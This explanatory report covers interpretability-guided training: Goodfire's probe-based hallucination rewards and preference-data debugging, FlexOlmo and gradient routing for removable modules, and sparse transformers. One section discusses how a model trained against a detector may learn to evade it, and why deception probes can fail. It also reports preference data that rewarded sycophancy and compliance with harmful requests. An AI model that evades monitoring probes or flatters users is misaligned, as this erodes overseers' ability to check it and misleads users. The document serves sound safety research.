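Goodfire's first published test of the approach was on hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. Checking such claims usually takes a person or a large model with web search, which is too slow and expensive after every step of reinforcement learning. But a model's activations often contain information about whether a claim is false, even when the model states it confidently. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used this information as a reward to train Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google.

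They began by collecting Gemma's answers to about 21,000 questions on subjects such as biography, medicine and law. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model, searched the web to check about five million claims in these answers and found 23% of them unsupported. It also graded Gemma's attempts to correct or withdraw the unsupported claims. The researchers then trained four probes to imitate Gemini's work:

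1. The first finds the factual claims in a text.
2. The second estimates the probability that each claim is a hallucination.
3. The third judges whether a correction has fixed the error.
4. The fourth judges whether a retraction has withdrawn the right part of the claim.

During reinforcement learning, the second probe flagged doubtful claims in the model's answers. For each claim, the model chose whether to keep, correct or retract it, and wrote a short passage doing so. The third or fourth probe scored the passage. The original Gemma also judged whether the passage was readable and specific, and the software multiplied these judgements by the probe's score, so a garbled correction received no reward even if the probe scored it highly.

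A frozen copy of the original Gemma processed each passage, and the reward probes read only the copy's activations. The model being trained could therefore raise its score only by writing something different, not by rearranging its own activations.

### What the 58% reduction includes

The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. If the original model made 100 false claims, 42 would remain, and the other 58 would disappear for three reasons:

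- The trained model makes 10 fewer false claims to begin with.
- Another 35 disappear because the system inserts corrections while the model is still writing. The model then avoids building on the error and may become more cautious.
- The remaining 13 are the net gain from correcting or retracting individual claims.

A developer who used the new weights without the probes would reduce hallucinations by 10%. The full 58% reduction also requires the model to write 32 versions of each correction or retraction, and the software to choose one with the probes' help. When Prasad and colleagues gave the original Gemma the same monitor and inserted its corrections, hallucinations fell by roughly 31%, so about half of the full reduction needed no reinforcement learning.

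The monitor caught 56% of the false claims that the trained model still made. Of the claims caught, the model corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. It therefore dealt properly with only about a third of its remaining false claims.

Goodfire says that using the probes is about 90 times cheaper than using Gemini. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 on calculating rewards for the first 300 training steps and estimate that Gemini would have cost $344,064. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a summary of the paper, puts the whole run of about 360 steps at roughly $2,500. The comparison leaves out the cost of preparing the probes, which required Gemini to check each of the five million claims twice and grade about 660,000 corrections and retractions. A developer pays that cost only once, so the saving grows with the amount of training.

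Gemini was too expensive to use as the reward, so the main results don't include a model trained that way. They include a cheaper alternative, in which Gemma graded its own corrections in words. When the software chose from 256 versions, those chosen using the probes were successful nearly 15 percentage points more often than those chosen using Gemma's grades. This supports the idea that the activations contain information the model doesn't put into words.

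The training had few visible side effects. The new model made almost as many claims per answer as the old one, 63.4 compared with 63.6, so it had not simply become vaguer. Its scores on ten standard benchmarks stayed within about one point of the original's, except on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where its score fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. Goodfire describes this as no degradation, but a two-point drop is probably not due to chance if the team used the full test of about 14,000 questions. The benchmark set-up also produced unusually low scores for Gemma. The original model scored 23.3% on a mathematics test for which Google reports 83.8%, so these tests may have missed some losses.

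Gemini supplied both the labels for the probes and the final grades. If it consistently misjudged a certain kind of claim, training would reward the mistake and the evaluation would not detect it. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand to reduce this risk. Their results cover one model and one style of question, and don't show whether the improvement would survive later fine-tuning. They list sycophancy, the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update, as future work.

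### Predicting what preference data will teach

In the hallucination experiment, Goodfire knew in advance what it wanted to fix. In June 2026 it published a method called predictive data debugging, for finding problems that nobody has thought to look for. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to preference data, in which each prompt comes with a preferred answer and a rejected one. Training on this data makes answers like the preferred ones more likely, so if the preferred answers happen to contain more emojis, the model may learn to use emojis.

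The main dataset was Dolci, about 260,000 pairs that the non-profit research institute Ai2 had assembled for its Olmo models. The method has four steps:

1. The researchers run both answers in every pair through the model before preference training, and a sparse autoencoder lists the active features.
2. They group related features, because an autoencoder often splits one behaviour into many narrow features.
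3. They sort the pairs by topic, using the features that appear in either answer.
4. For each topic, they measure whether a group of features appears more often in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, and compare the difference with that in the rest of the data.

Suppose that, in pairs about weapons, features linked to refusal appear in 20% of preferred answers and 60% of rejected ones, a difference of −40 points. In the rest of the data the difference is +5, so the score for this topic is −45. The researchers would predict that training will make the model refuse less often when asked about weapons. They compare the topic with the rest of the data because preferred answers may be longer, and longer answers activate more features of every kind.

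Bhalla and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci and measured how its features had changed. Their predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in those changes (an R² of 0.9). A second version of the method, which looks for effects limited to certain kinds of prompt, accounted for 58%. Some of these kinds of prompt make up only about 0.1% of the data, or roughly 260 pairs. The test prompts also came from Dolci, so the results do not show how well the method predicts behaviour on prompts unlike those in Dolci.

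The method led the team to several faults in the preference data. Some preferred answers complied with dangerous requests that users had presented as fiction, and training on Dolci made models comply with harmful requests more often. In another group of pairs, the preferred answers flattered people who had nonsensical theories of physics. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a third group that a developer would probably not think to test for, in which users asked for stories about characters whose flatulence kills the fish in a pond. The preferred answers supplied the stories and the rejected ones declined.

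### Finding a fault is easier than removing it

To remove an unwanted behaviour, Bhalla and colleagues tried filtering the data, steering, inoculation prompting and reward shaping. Reward shaping subtracts points for a chosen feature:

new reward = old reward − λ × feature score

Suppose two answers are equally helpful, but the old reward gives 1.0 to the one with bold text and 0.7 to the plain one. If the feature score for bold text is 0.6 in the first answer and zero in the second, setting λ to 0.5 gives both a reward of 0.7, so the reward no longer favours bold text. Developers can also add points to encourage a behaviour.

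In tests on four models with 7 to 70 billion weights, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. The models kept much of the general improvement from preference training. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent benefit here, and steering helped only after the team changed how they applied it.

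The corrections often affected more than their target. In one experiment, the researchers tried to reduce one formatting habit at a time, such as bold text, tables or emojis. Most methods reduced the other habits too, as if they were acting on formatting in general. Methods based on sparse autoencoder features affected the other habits less, but were also less effective. A developer may not mind losing some emojis along with the bold text, but it would matter more if reducing flattery also made the model less friendly.

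Rarer behaviours were harder to remove. Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce four that training had increased, which were the physics flattery, questionable fan fiction, the ability to recognise benchmark questions and invented web links on sensitive subjects. Their best method reduced each on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable, and it was partial. Filtering out the fan-fiction pairs did not stop the fan fiction from increasing, and the team later found a larger set of similar examples in data from an earlier training stage. Deleting a faulty line of ordinary software stops it from running, but the earlier training had already shaped the model's weights.

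The team also planted faults in the data to check its removal methods. They rewrote 5% of the training examples to mention goblins, and the resulting model mentioned them in about half of its answers on one set of tests. All four kinds of intervention reduced these mentions substantially. Where a method needed a goblin direction, the researchers derived it from texts they had generated for that purpose, so this was mainly a test of removing a known fault. OpenAI's goblins, by contrast, came from a reward in reinforcement learning. Goodfire plans to extend its predictions to that stage but has not yet done so.

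Ai2 (2026) supports Goodfire's account of what was in Dolci and credits the company with tracing part of the increase in harmful answers to particular pairs. Goodfire could do this because Ai2 publishes the data, training recipes and intermediate checkpoints. However, Ai2 is Goodfire's partner, and its description of the work includes no new experiment.

### Silico and the charge of alchemy

Goodfire sells these techniques through Silico, a platform it launched in April 2026. On the product page, *Build AI models the way you write software*, Goodfire offers to show customers which features contribute to a prediction, diagnose problems such as undertraining and debug failures before release. An AI agent plans and runs the experiments. The company has since been adding its data-debugging tools to the platform. The page is an advertisement and gives no success rates, so the published papers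 are better evidence of what the tools can do.

Bereska objects that Goodfire is "adding precision to the alchemy". Researchers can control training more precisely and still not know why a method works. Some of Goodfire's own results fit this description. The same intervention worked for one behaviour and failed for another, and results varied widely with the tool used to detect a feature. In the hallucination paper, Prasad and colleagues say that the mechanisms behind the change in the model remain elusive.

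But Goodfire also predicted broad changes from the data before training and then checked its predictions, as scientists do when they test a hypothesis. McGrath argues that developers can make useful progress without fully explaining a model, because broad traits such as verbosity or caution are fairly easy to detect and shape. Bhalla and colleagues found it easy to make a model more playful, but general sycophancy was much harder to change. Increasing the correction returned sycophancy to roughly its level before preference training, which was already high, and strong corrections made the model less capable.

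McGrath and Bereska may disagree less than the advertising suggests. McGrath also writes that the field needs to better understand why these techniques work and where they fail. Silico's slogan implies more control than either paper demonstrates.

### Does a detector still work after training on it?

Other critics worry that Goodfire's approach could damage the tools developers use to check a model. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, quotes two of them in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Mowshowitz later called training on interpretability "The Most Forbidden Technique". They argue that a model trained to satisfy a detector may learn to avoid detection instead of changing its behaviour.

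Suppose a model gives 100 bad answers and a detector catches 90. If training fixes those 90, 10 bad answers remain. If training fixes only 45 of them and turns the other 45 into bad answers that the detector misses, 55 remain. The detector catches none of the remaining bad answers in either case, so the developers need another way to tell the two cases apart.

McGrath agrees that this is a danger when developers train a model directly through a probe. His first answer is to run the probe on the frozen copy, because the model in training cannot change the activations that the probe reads. Prasad and colleagues also ran their reward probes on the trained model's own activations. The rate of successful corrections, as graded by Gemini, was essentially the same as with the frozen copy. This is the best evidence that the probes kept working, but it comes from a single run, and Prasad and colleagues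 acknowledge that further training might change the result.

A frozen copy also doesn't prevent the model from finding words that mislead the probe. Conventional reward models, which score a finished answer, already carry this risk. One reply to the Google DeepMind researcher's post points out that such a reward model is much like a probe on a network's last layer. On that view, Goodfire's experiment departs less from existing practice than the word "forbidden" implies.

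McGrath's second proposal is to use different tools for training and testing. Fast tools such as sparse autoencoders could guide the training, while slower ones, including AI agents that investigate a model at length, would examine the result. He acknowledges that this is untested. If the two sets of tools rest on the same assumptions about how networks represent ideas, they may fail together. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, McGrath and Balsam accept that their techniques are immature and probably should not be used on frontier models yet.

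Byrnes thinks that training language models on interpretability in a straightforward way is almost certainly a very bad idea. He defends the practice only for a possible brain-like system that keeps its beliefs separate from its desires, a narrower defence than his title might suggest. A detector could read the system's beliefs, and the resulting reward would change only its desires, so training would not directly undermine what the detector reads. In a comment on *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, he said he had "No opinion on Goodfire".

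Byrnes later noted in a correction that even if the reward cannot change what the detector reads, it can reinforce a behaviour that happens to escape detection. This also applies to the frozen copy, so separating the detector from the model being trained reduces but doesn't remove the pressure to evade it.

The Google DeepMind researcher argues that such questions call for experiments, because nobody knows how much harder a probe is to defeat when the training gradient does not pass through it. The researcher is more worried that repeatedly retraining a probe during training might make a model difficult to probe at all. The researcher also questions how much developers would lose, because interpretability has not yet proved reliable for auditing models. Critics replied that developers need at least one detector that is not used in training. They also expect companies to adopt any profitable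 technique unless someone first proves that it is harmful.

Other studies of probes, which did not use the probe as the reward, give mixed results. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) fitted a probe to detect whether a problem's answer could be derived, using a model that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning, and applied the probe unchanged afterwards. In ten runs in which the model's behaviour collapsed, the probe still gave a derivable problem a higher score than an underivable one between 92% and 99% of the time. But after training, the average score for underivable problems was positive, which had originally meant "derivable", so a developer who kept the old cutoff would have misclassified many of them as derivable.

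*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) discusses a case in which probes for deception did worse than chance on new subjects after training that never targeted the probes. It argues that this does not show models hiding what they know, because the probes may never have measured truth. A probe can therefore fail without any pressure to evade it, so we cannot tell from its failure alone why it failed.

Neither of Goodfire's main experiments appears to have been replicated independently. The closest outside work is *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (2026), which trains a small reward model to score a language model's reasoning from its internal attention patterns. The paper reports that this helps in reinforcement learning, which supports the general idea of rewards based on a model's internals, but it does not test Goodfire's probes or Goodfire's 58% figure.

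## Building a model from separate parts: FlexOlmo and gradient routing

Goodfire found it hard to remove a behaviour once training had shaped a model's weights. Developers could instead decide before training which weights may learn what, and later delete or replace only the relevant ones. Each group of weights would then be something like a module of the tax program. The deductions module has a known function, the rest of the program depends on it only through the figure it passes on, and the program can still work out a person's income without it. A part of a network needs the same three properties to be useful as a module.

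### Why ordinary experts are not modules

Mixture-of-experts models look modular. Each mixture-of-experts layer replaces a single large feed-forward block with many small ones, called experts. For each token, a router scores every expert and converts the scores into probabilities. Only the few experts with the highest probabilities process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by that expert's probability.

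In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) tested whether a few of these experts can work without the others. Their ordinary model had 128 experts per layer and used eight for each token. For each subject, such as physics or health, they kept only the experts the router used most. Scores fell by about 10 points when they kept a quarter of the experts and about 15 when they kept an eighth.

One reason is that ordinary experts tend to specialise in kinds of word, such as prepositions, rather than in subjects. Ai2's summary of the work, *EMO* (2026), gives the example of a health article, whose words an ordinary model's router mostly treats like those of any other text that uses "the" or "your". A complete answer about health contains every kind of word, so it needs most of the experts.

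A penalty that developers add to the loss can make this worse. It stops the router from sending nearly all tokens to a few favourite experts, which would leave the others untrained:

penalty = n × the sum over all experts of f × P

Here n is the number of experts, f is the share of tokens an expert receives and P is the average probability the router gives it. Suppose there are two experts, each token goes to one of them, and P equals f. An even split gives 2 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1, and a 90:10 split gives 2 × (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 1.64. Developers often calculate the penalty over only a few documents at a time. If these are all medical, the penalty pushes the router to spread medical text across all the experts.

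### How FlexOlmo trains its experts apart

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, describe a mixture-of-experts model from Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI) whose experts come from different owners of data. A hospital or publisher may be unable to share its documents but willing to share weights trained on them. The method has three steps:

1. Ai2 trains a public model with seven billion weights on a trillion tokens of web text.
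2. Each owner takes a copy and adds a second feed-forward block to every layer, identical at first to the public one. The owner trains only the new blocks and their part of the router, on 50 billion tokens of its own data. The public blocks and the attention layers stay frozen.
3. Ai2 places all the new blocks side by side in one model, next to the public blocks.

The owners train their experts separately, but each expert learns to work with the same frozen public expert. Without this shared expert in training, the combined model's average score was 38.8, compared with 46.7 for the full method before any router tuning.

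The router is harder to build in parts, because it normally learns by comparing all the experts on all the data. In FlexOlmo, each expert has its own row of numbers, and its score for a token is the inner product of that row and the token's activations. The row starts as the average of numerical summaries of the owner's documents, and the owner then trains it against the public expert's fixed row. Ai2 only has to stack the rows to build the complete router.

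The mathematics and code experts have therefore each competed with the public expert but never with each other. To compensate, Shi and colleagues subtract a fixed amount from every new expert's score. Suppose a token gets 1.0 from the public row, 1.4 from the mathematics row and 1.2 from the code row. Subtracting 0.3 from each new expert's score leaves mathematics above the public expert, at 1.1, but puts code below it, at 0.9.

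In an optional fourth step, each owner finds public documents that resemble its private ones, and Ai2 tunes the router on them. FlexOlmo's best average scores include this step, so they involve some training after the parts are combined, though not on the private documents themselves.

### What the combined model gained

In the main experiments, the team simulated the data owners with seven datasets it already had: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational texts, mathematics and Reddit posts. The table gives results from a smaller version with the public expert and one expert each for mathematics, code and educational texts.

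| Model | Average score | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| Mathematics expert alone | 42.5 | 50.4 | 18.1 |
| Code expert alone | 27.5 | 6.0 | 22.4 |
| Weighted average of the models' weights | 42.2 | 18.5 | 14.8 |
| Weighted average of the models' predictions | 43.4 | 21.2 | 22.3 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 | 50.7 | 17.3 |
| Joint training, same computation | 46.3 | 49.4 | 22.2 |
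| Joint training, twice the computation | 51.5 | 53.4 | 27.0 |

FlexOlmo beat every other merging method the team tried. It also beat a jointly trained model that used the same amount of computation but saw only half the data. A jointly trained model that saw all the data scored 3.7 points higher than FlexOlmo, which is a fair estimate of how much performance is lost here by training the parts separately.

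The average score rose from 42.4 for the public model to 52.4 for the full version, which includes all seven private experts. That is a relative gain of about 24%, compared with the 41% claimed in the paper's abstract. The full model has 37 billion weights and uses 20 billion of them for each token, so it takes much more computation to run than the public model.

### When an owner withdraws

If an owner withdraws, Ai2 deletes that owner's expert and its row in the router. In the basic version, the owner's data has not affected any other weights, so the design guarantees complete removal. Few other methods offer this. The optional tuning weakens the guarantee slightly, because it also adjusts the other owners' rows, using public documents selected by a classifier trained on the private data.

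To measure the effect of removing an expert, the team removed the one trained on news. The model got worse at writing news, and its scores on unrelated tasks hardly changed. This test left little room for a large drop, because the public model already scored 76.0 for news writing and the full model only 80.7. Removing the mathematics expert could lower performance far more, since the public model scored 8.2 in mathematics and the full model 48.5.

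An owner that shares weights also reveals a little of its data. Shi and colleagues gave the model the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 private mathematics documents and ten tries at continuing each one. It closely reproduced 0.7% of the documents, compared with 0.1% for a model that had never seen them. The researchers recommend that owners of sensitive data use a training method with formal privacy guarantees.

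FlexOlmo's full-size experts soon make a model too large for ordinary computers. *FlexMoRE* (2026), an independent Danish project, replaces most of them with low-rank updates to the public expert, like the ones Git-Theta stores. According to Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026), FlexMoRE's best version outperformed a model with full-size experts while using less than a third of the weights. Unlike a full-size expert, a low-rank expert is only a list of changes to the public expert, so developers cannot replace the public expert without checking every low-rank expert built on it.

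### Reinforcement learning breaks the separation

FlexOlmo covers pretraining, but flattery and goblins arose later, during reinforcement learning. *Train separately, merge together* reports that when Ai2 tried to train separate experts at that stage, the reward stayed flat and the model did not learn as long as the shared layers were frozen. Ai2's explanation is that feed-forward blocks can hold new knowledge, but new behaviours also require changes to attention and other shared weights.

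In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) therefore let each expert change more of the shared weights as its training proceeds. These weights stay frozen during further pretraining. During fine-tuning, the layers that handle input and output tokens may change, and during reinforcement learning, all the shared weights may change. The team then averages the resulting versions of the shared weights and trains the router on 5% of the fine-tuning data from all the subjects.

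The combined model scored 49.1 on average. A single model retrained on all the new data scored 47.8 without the further pretraining and 50.5 with it. The main attraction of separate experts is that updates require less training. If developers add ten subjects one at a time and retrain on everything each time, they process 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 subjects' worth of data, whereas separate experts require only ten, plus brief router training.

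Updates also stayed fairly local. When the team replaced the code expert with a better one, the code score rose by 16.5 points and the other scores barely moved. Adding experts was less tidy, as the scores after each addition show:

| Model | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.9 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| + mathematics expert | 43.4 | 57.9 | 20.2 | 21.0 | 69.5 |
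| + code expert | 38.5 | 58.5 | 48.1 | 19.9 | 72.4 |
| + tool-use expert | 40.6 | 56.5 | 48.3 | 45.8 | 74.9 |
| + safety expert | 38.7 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 |

Morrison and colleagues conclude that the experts do not interfere with each other, which is about right for mathematics and code. When the team added the last two experts, the mathematics score fell by 2.3 points and the code score rose by 1.8. But the chat score, which covers open-ended answers and following instructions, fell by about ten points overall. Full retraining lowered the chat score less, to 43.2. The original model's feed-forward blocks remained unchanged as one of the five experts, so keeping the old weights was not enough to keep the old behaviour.

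The mathematics expert also had the side effect of raising the safety score by 18 points before the team added a safety expert. This may be because the team mixed general fine-tuning data into each expert's training.

### Letting subjects emerge

FlexOlmo's developers have to decide in advance which subjects get an expert. EMO, which Ai2 released in May 2026, determines this during training. For each document, the software averages the router's probabilities over all the tokens and picks a pool of the experts with the highest averages. Every token in the document can use only experts from that pool. A medical article might be limited to 32 of the 128 experts, and a film review to a different 32.

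Wang and colleagues vary the size of the pool at random so that the model does not learn to depend on one size. They also calculate the balancing penalty over many documents at once. The router can then keep the penalty low by using different experts for different documents, instead of spreading each document over all the experts.

EMO lost about one point when the researchers kept only a quarter of its experts for a subject, and three when they kept only an eighth. Its experts also formed groups for topics such as health and US politics. With all its experts, EMO scored 0.8 to 1.9 points below the ordinary model on four of five sets of tests and 0.4 above it on the other, so the modular structure lowered scores only slightly.

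Nobody assigns the topics, so developers have to discover them afterwards, as they do with the features of a sparse autoencoder. This means they could not reserve a group of experts for flattery in advance. Ai2 also says that updating one group without disrupting the full model is an open problem.

### Gradient routing

To reserve a place for something specific, developers can control where the model learns it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a method in which the whole network processes every example, but a mask decides which parts may learn from it. In its simplest form, the training step for each weight becomes:

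new weight = old weight − learning rate × mask × gradient

A mask of 1 lets the change through and 0 blocks it. In the toy customer-service model, ordinary training on greetings (warmth w + v) also spoiled replies to complaints (warmth 2w), because it raised both weights. If the mask for greetings is 0 for w and 1 for v, training raises v from 0 to 2 and leaves w at 1, so greetings reach their target of 3 and complaints stay at 2. The developers can later set v back to zero, which removes the added warmth from greetings and changes nothing else.

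In real data, some examples will lack the right label. Suppose v has reached 2 and the model is trained on an unlabelled greeting, so no mask applies. The model still uses v, so its answer is already right, the gradient is zero and w does not change. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. If v belonged to a separate expert that handled only labelled greetings, it would not contribute to this answer. The loss would be (w − 3)², training would raise w, and deleting v would no longer remove what the model learned from greetings.

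The researchers tested gradient routing on a model with 28 million weights, trained on children's stories, by trying to remove what it had learned from stories that mention forests or trees. In a comparison model, one set of experts processed the labelled forest stories and another set processed everything else. Deleting the forest experts made that model worse at forest stories only if every such story was labelled. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than retraining from scratch without the labelled stories did. However, it also raised the loss on other stories, and the increase grew with the amount of data routed.

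The deletion was less selective in a larger model, with 700 million weights. The team confined learning from 20 words connected with virology, such as "virus" and "DNA", to a small region, then deleted the region. The loss on virology texts rose by 1.69, but the loss on general web text rose more, by 1.94. A short round of training on general text repaired most of the damage. After further training on two virology examples, the loss was still 0.18 higher than at the start on virology texts, but only 0.03 higher on general text.

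Cloud and colleagues also applied the method to a behaviour. They used reinforcement learning to train an agent to walk to one of two squares on a small grid, a diamond or a ghost, and wanted it to prefer diamonds. In most episodes the square it reached was unlabelled, so the reward could not depend on which one it was. In the few labelled episodes, masks directed the training updates to a diamond expert or a ghost expert. With labels for 5% of the squares, using only the diamond expert worked about as well as other methods did with six times as many labels. A habit such as flattery is much harder to label than arrival at a square, and the agent must still act sensibly without the ghost expert.

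### Removing biology from a language model

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) improve the method in a project connected with Anthropic's fellowship programme. In every layer, they reserve one of the 32 attention heads (parallel units within an attention block) and 64 feed-forward units for the subject they want to remove. Labelled examples of that subject can change only the reserved weights. On some of the other examples, the software sets the reserved weights to zero so the model learns to work without them. Uncertain examples train the whole network as usual.

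In the first experiment, the researchers trained a model with 64 million weights on English and Spanish stories, deliberately leaving a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. They then removed Spanish from the model, which left it knowing about as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it. By this measure, only about 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network. Leakage was lower in larger models, but the researchers tested only models with 8 to 64 million weights.

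The second experiment removed knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. Shilov and colleagues measure each loss of ability in terms of training computation. A loss of 5% means that an ordinary model would have done equally well with 5% less computation.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out biology articles | about 95% | 7% | −10% |
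| Also leave out the related fields | about 95% | 67% | −15% |
| Delete the reserved weights | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The negative figures are improvements, because the filtered models were trained on other articles in the time saved. Deletion removed the most biology, with only a small loss on general topics (the paper gives 5% in one place and 6% in another). The 38% loss in related fields is substantial. Some of it is unavoidable, since medicine depends on biology, but the change is not local enough for a developer who wants to keep a model's medical knowledge.

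The team then retrained each model on a mixture that was half biology to see how quickly it relearned the subject. Retraining took 50 steps to undo an established method that corrupts a finished model's knowledge, and 350 steps to undo the deletion of the reserved weights. Those 350 steps contained about 92 million tokens of biology, roughly two-thirds as many as the original training data. In this test, deletion lasted about as long as filtering the biology articles out of the training data, which took 350 steps to undo with the stricter filter and 325 with the weaker one. However, the knowledge at first returned faster after deletion than in a weakly filtered model of equal general ability, which suggests that deletion had removed some of it only superficially.

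One training run with the standard settings can't produce both a full model for trusted researchers and a reduced one for everyone else, because the model learned biology poorly even before the deletion, with a loss of 85%. Looser masks reduced that to 30% but left more biology in the model after the deletion. All these results come from small models and measure only the loss on text, so they don't show that a large model would lose a dangerous skill. A user could also paste the missing biology into the prompt.

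### Owners, subjects and the missing interface

FlexOlmo divides a model by who supplied the data, while gradient routing divides it by what the model learns. A publisher that withdraws its articles needs the division by supplier. After Ai2 deletes the publisher's expert, no weights trained on those articles remain, but the model can still write news. A developer who wants a model without knowledge of dangerous viruses needs gradient routing, because such knowledge can come from any source and an expert trained on one laboratory's papers would not contain all of it.

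The income module passes on a whole number, and neither method has an interface that simple. An expert outputs a list of thousands of numbers, which the layer adds to the model's running total, and later layers may use any of them for any purpose. The list's format is fixed, but nothing specifies what the numbers mean, so a good score for one expert does not guarantee how the combined model will behave.

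The results support this. In two cases, nobody could have calculated the combined model's score from the separate models' scores. The code expert scored 22.4 on code by itself, while FlexOlmo, which contains an expert trained on the same data, scored 17.3. On a group of nine multiple-choice tests, the combined model scored 71.0, higher than the public model's 68.4, which none of the three new experts matched.

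The best evidence that separation can make changes more local is the replaced code expert, which brought a large improvement in one subject and left the rest almost unchanged. But developers still have to test whether a particular change stays local. If any of FlexOlmo's seven owners may withdraw, there are 2⁷ = 128 possible models, and one withdrawal could leave Ai2 running a combination that nobody has tried.

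The guarantee of removal is also hard to maintain through later training. Once reinforcement learning has changed the attention layers and the team has averaged them, deleting the mathematics expert does not remove the effects of mathematics training on those shared weights.

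## Training networks to be readable: sparse transformers and concept-based models

FlexOlmo's experts pass on thousands of numbers whose meaning nobody has specified. A network might be easier to follow if it had far fewer connections, or if some of its internal numbers stood for named concepts from the start. OpenAI has trained small models with very few connections, and Guide Labs has built a language model that bases its predictions partly on a list of such concepts. Both companies assume ordinary networks are hard to read, which Cammarata disputes.

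### Setting most weights to zero

In an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind most language models, almost every weight is nonzero. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the result as a dense web of connections that is hard to decipher. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which each neuron has only a few connections. In the sparsest, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

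Training starts with a dense network. After every step, the software keeps the weights with the largest magnitude in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. Over the first half of training, it gradually reduces the number of weights it keeps. With so few connections, the network is less able to spread one concept over many neurons.

The models learned only to predict Python code. To study them, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to close quoted text with the same quotation mark, single or double, that opened it.

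For each task they looked for the smallest circuit that can still do the job. They gave every node, such as a neuron, its own on/off switch. A node that is switched off always produces its average value from the training data, so it carries no information about the current text. The software then adjusts the switches to minimise:

task loss + c × number of nodes left on

Here c is the penalty for keeping a node. If c is 0.001, a node is worth keeping only if switching it off would raise the task loss by more than 0.001. The researchers usually looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which means the circuit typically assigns the right token a probability of about 86%.

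Averaged over the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted Python code equally well.

### How one model closes a quotation mark

The complete circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine edges, which are the nonzero weights that connect nodes. It works in two steps:

1. Near the start of the network, one neuron becomes active at an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another takes a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.
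2. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. A positive value makes the model close with a double mark, and a negative value with a single one.

An attention head copies information by taking a weighted average of the earlier tokens' values. Suppose the opening quotation mark has a score of 5 and three other tokens have scores of 0. The head raises e to the power of each score, which gives about 148 for the mark and 1 for each of the others, so the mark gets 148/151, or 98%, of the weight. If a single mark has the value −1 and the other tokens have the value 0, the head outputs −0.98, and the model closes the quotation with a single mark.

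Gao and colleagues tested whether their circuits were sufficient by switching off every node outside them, and the models still did the tasks. They also tested whether the circuits were necessary by switching off only the circuits, and performance collapsed. Both tests are needed because a circuit could be sufficient but unnecessary if the network had a second copy of it, and a single node could be necessary without being able to do the task alone.

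Replacing a node's value with its average is a fairly lenient way to switch it off. A stricter test replaces the values of the supposedly irrelevant nodes with values taken at random from other texts, and Gao and colleagues found this test much harder to pass.

The circuit is also not self-contained. Its four main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this task uses only nine of them. Some of its nodes also respond to other things in Python code, so changing them could have side effects.

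### Predicting a mistake from a circuit

The researchers used a second circuit to predict errors they had not yet seen. Python lists use square brackets, so a list inside another list may have to end with two closing brackets. The model detects opening brackets, averages the detector's value over all the tokens so far, and closes with two brackets if the average is high enough.

An average is a poor way to count because it also depends on the length of the text. The table uses invented numbers and a threshold of 0.15.

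| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Model's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One | One |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two | Two |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One | Two |
| Simple list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | Two | One |

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of error from the circuit, then produced them in the model. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. These predictions are much stronger evidence than a plausible label for a neuron.

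Each circuit took a researcher about a day of work to understand, including removing leftover nodes by hand. The team examined only three tasks this closely and chose them because they looked simple. Even so, the six main channels in the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could have traced the circuit without examples of the task.

### Computing costs and larger models

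Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. One reason is that AI chips get most of their speed from circuits that multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, these circuits perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Scattered nonzero weights don't fit into solid blocks, so the software either multiplies many zeros or uses the slower part of the chip. Gao and colleagues expect to improve their methods but conclude that sparse models of this kind cannot become as efficient as dense ones.

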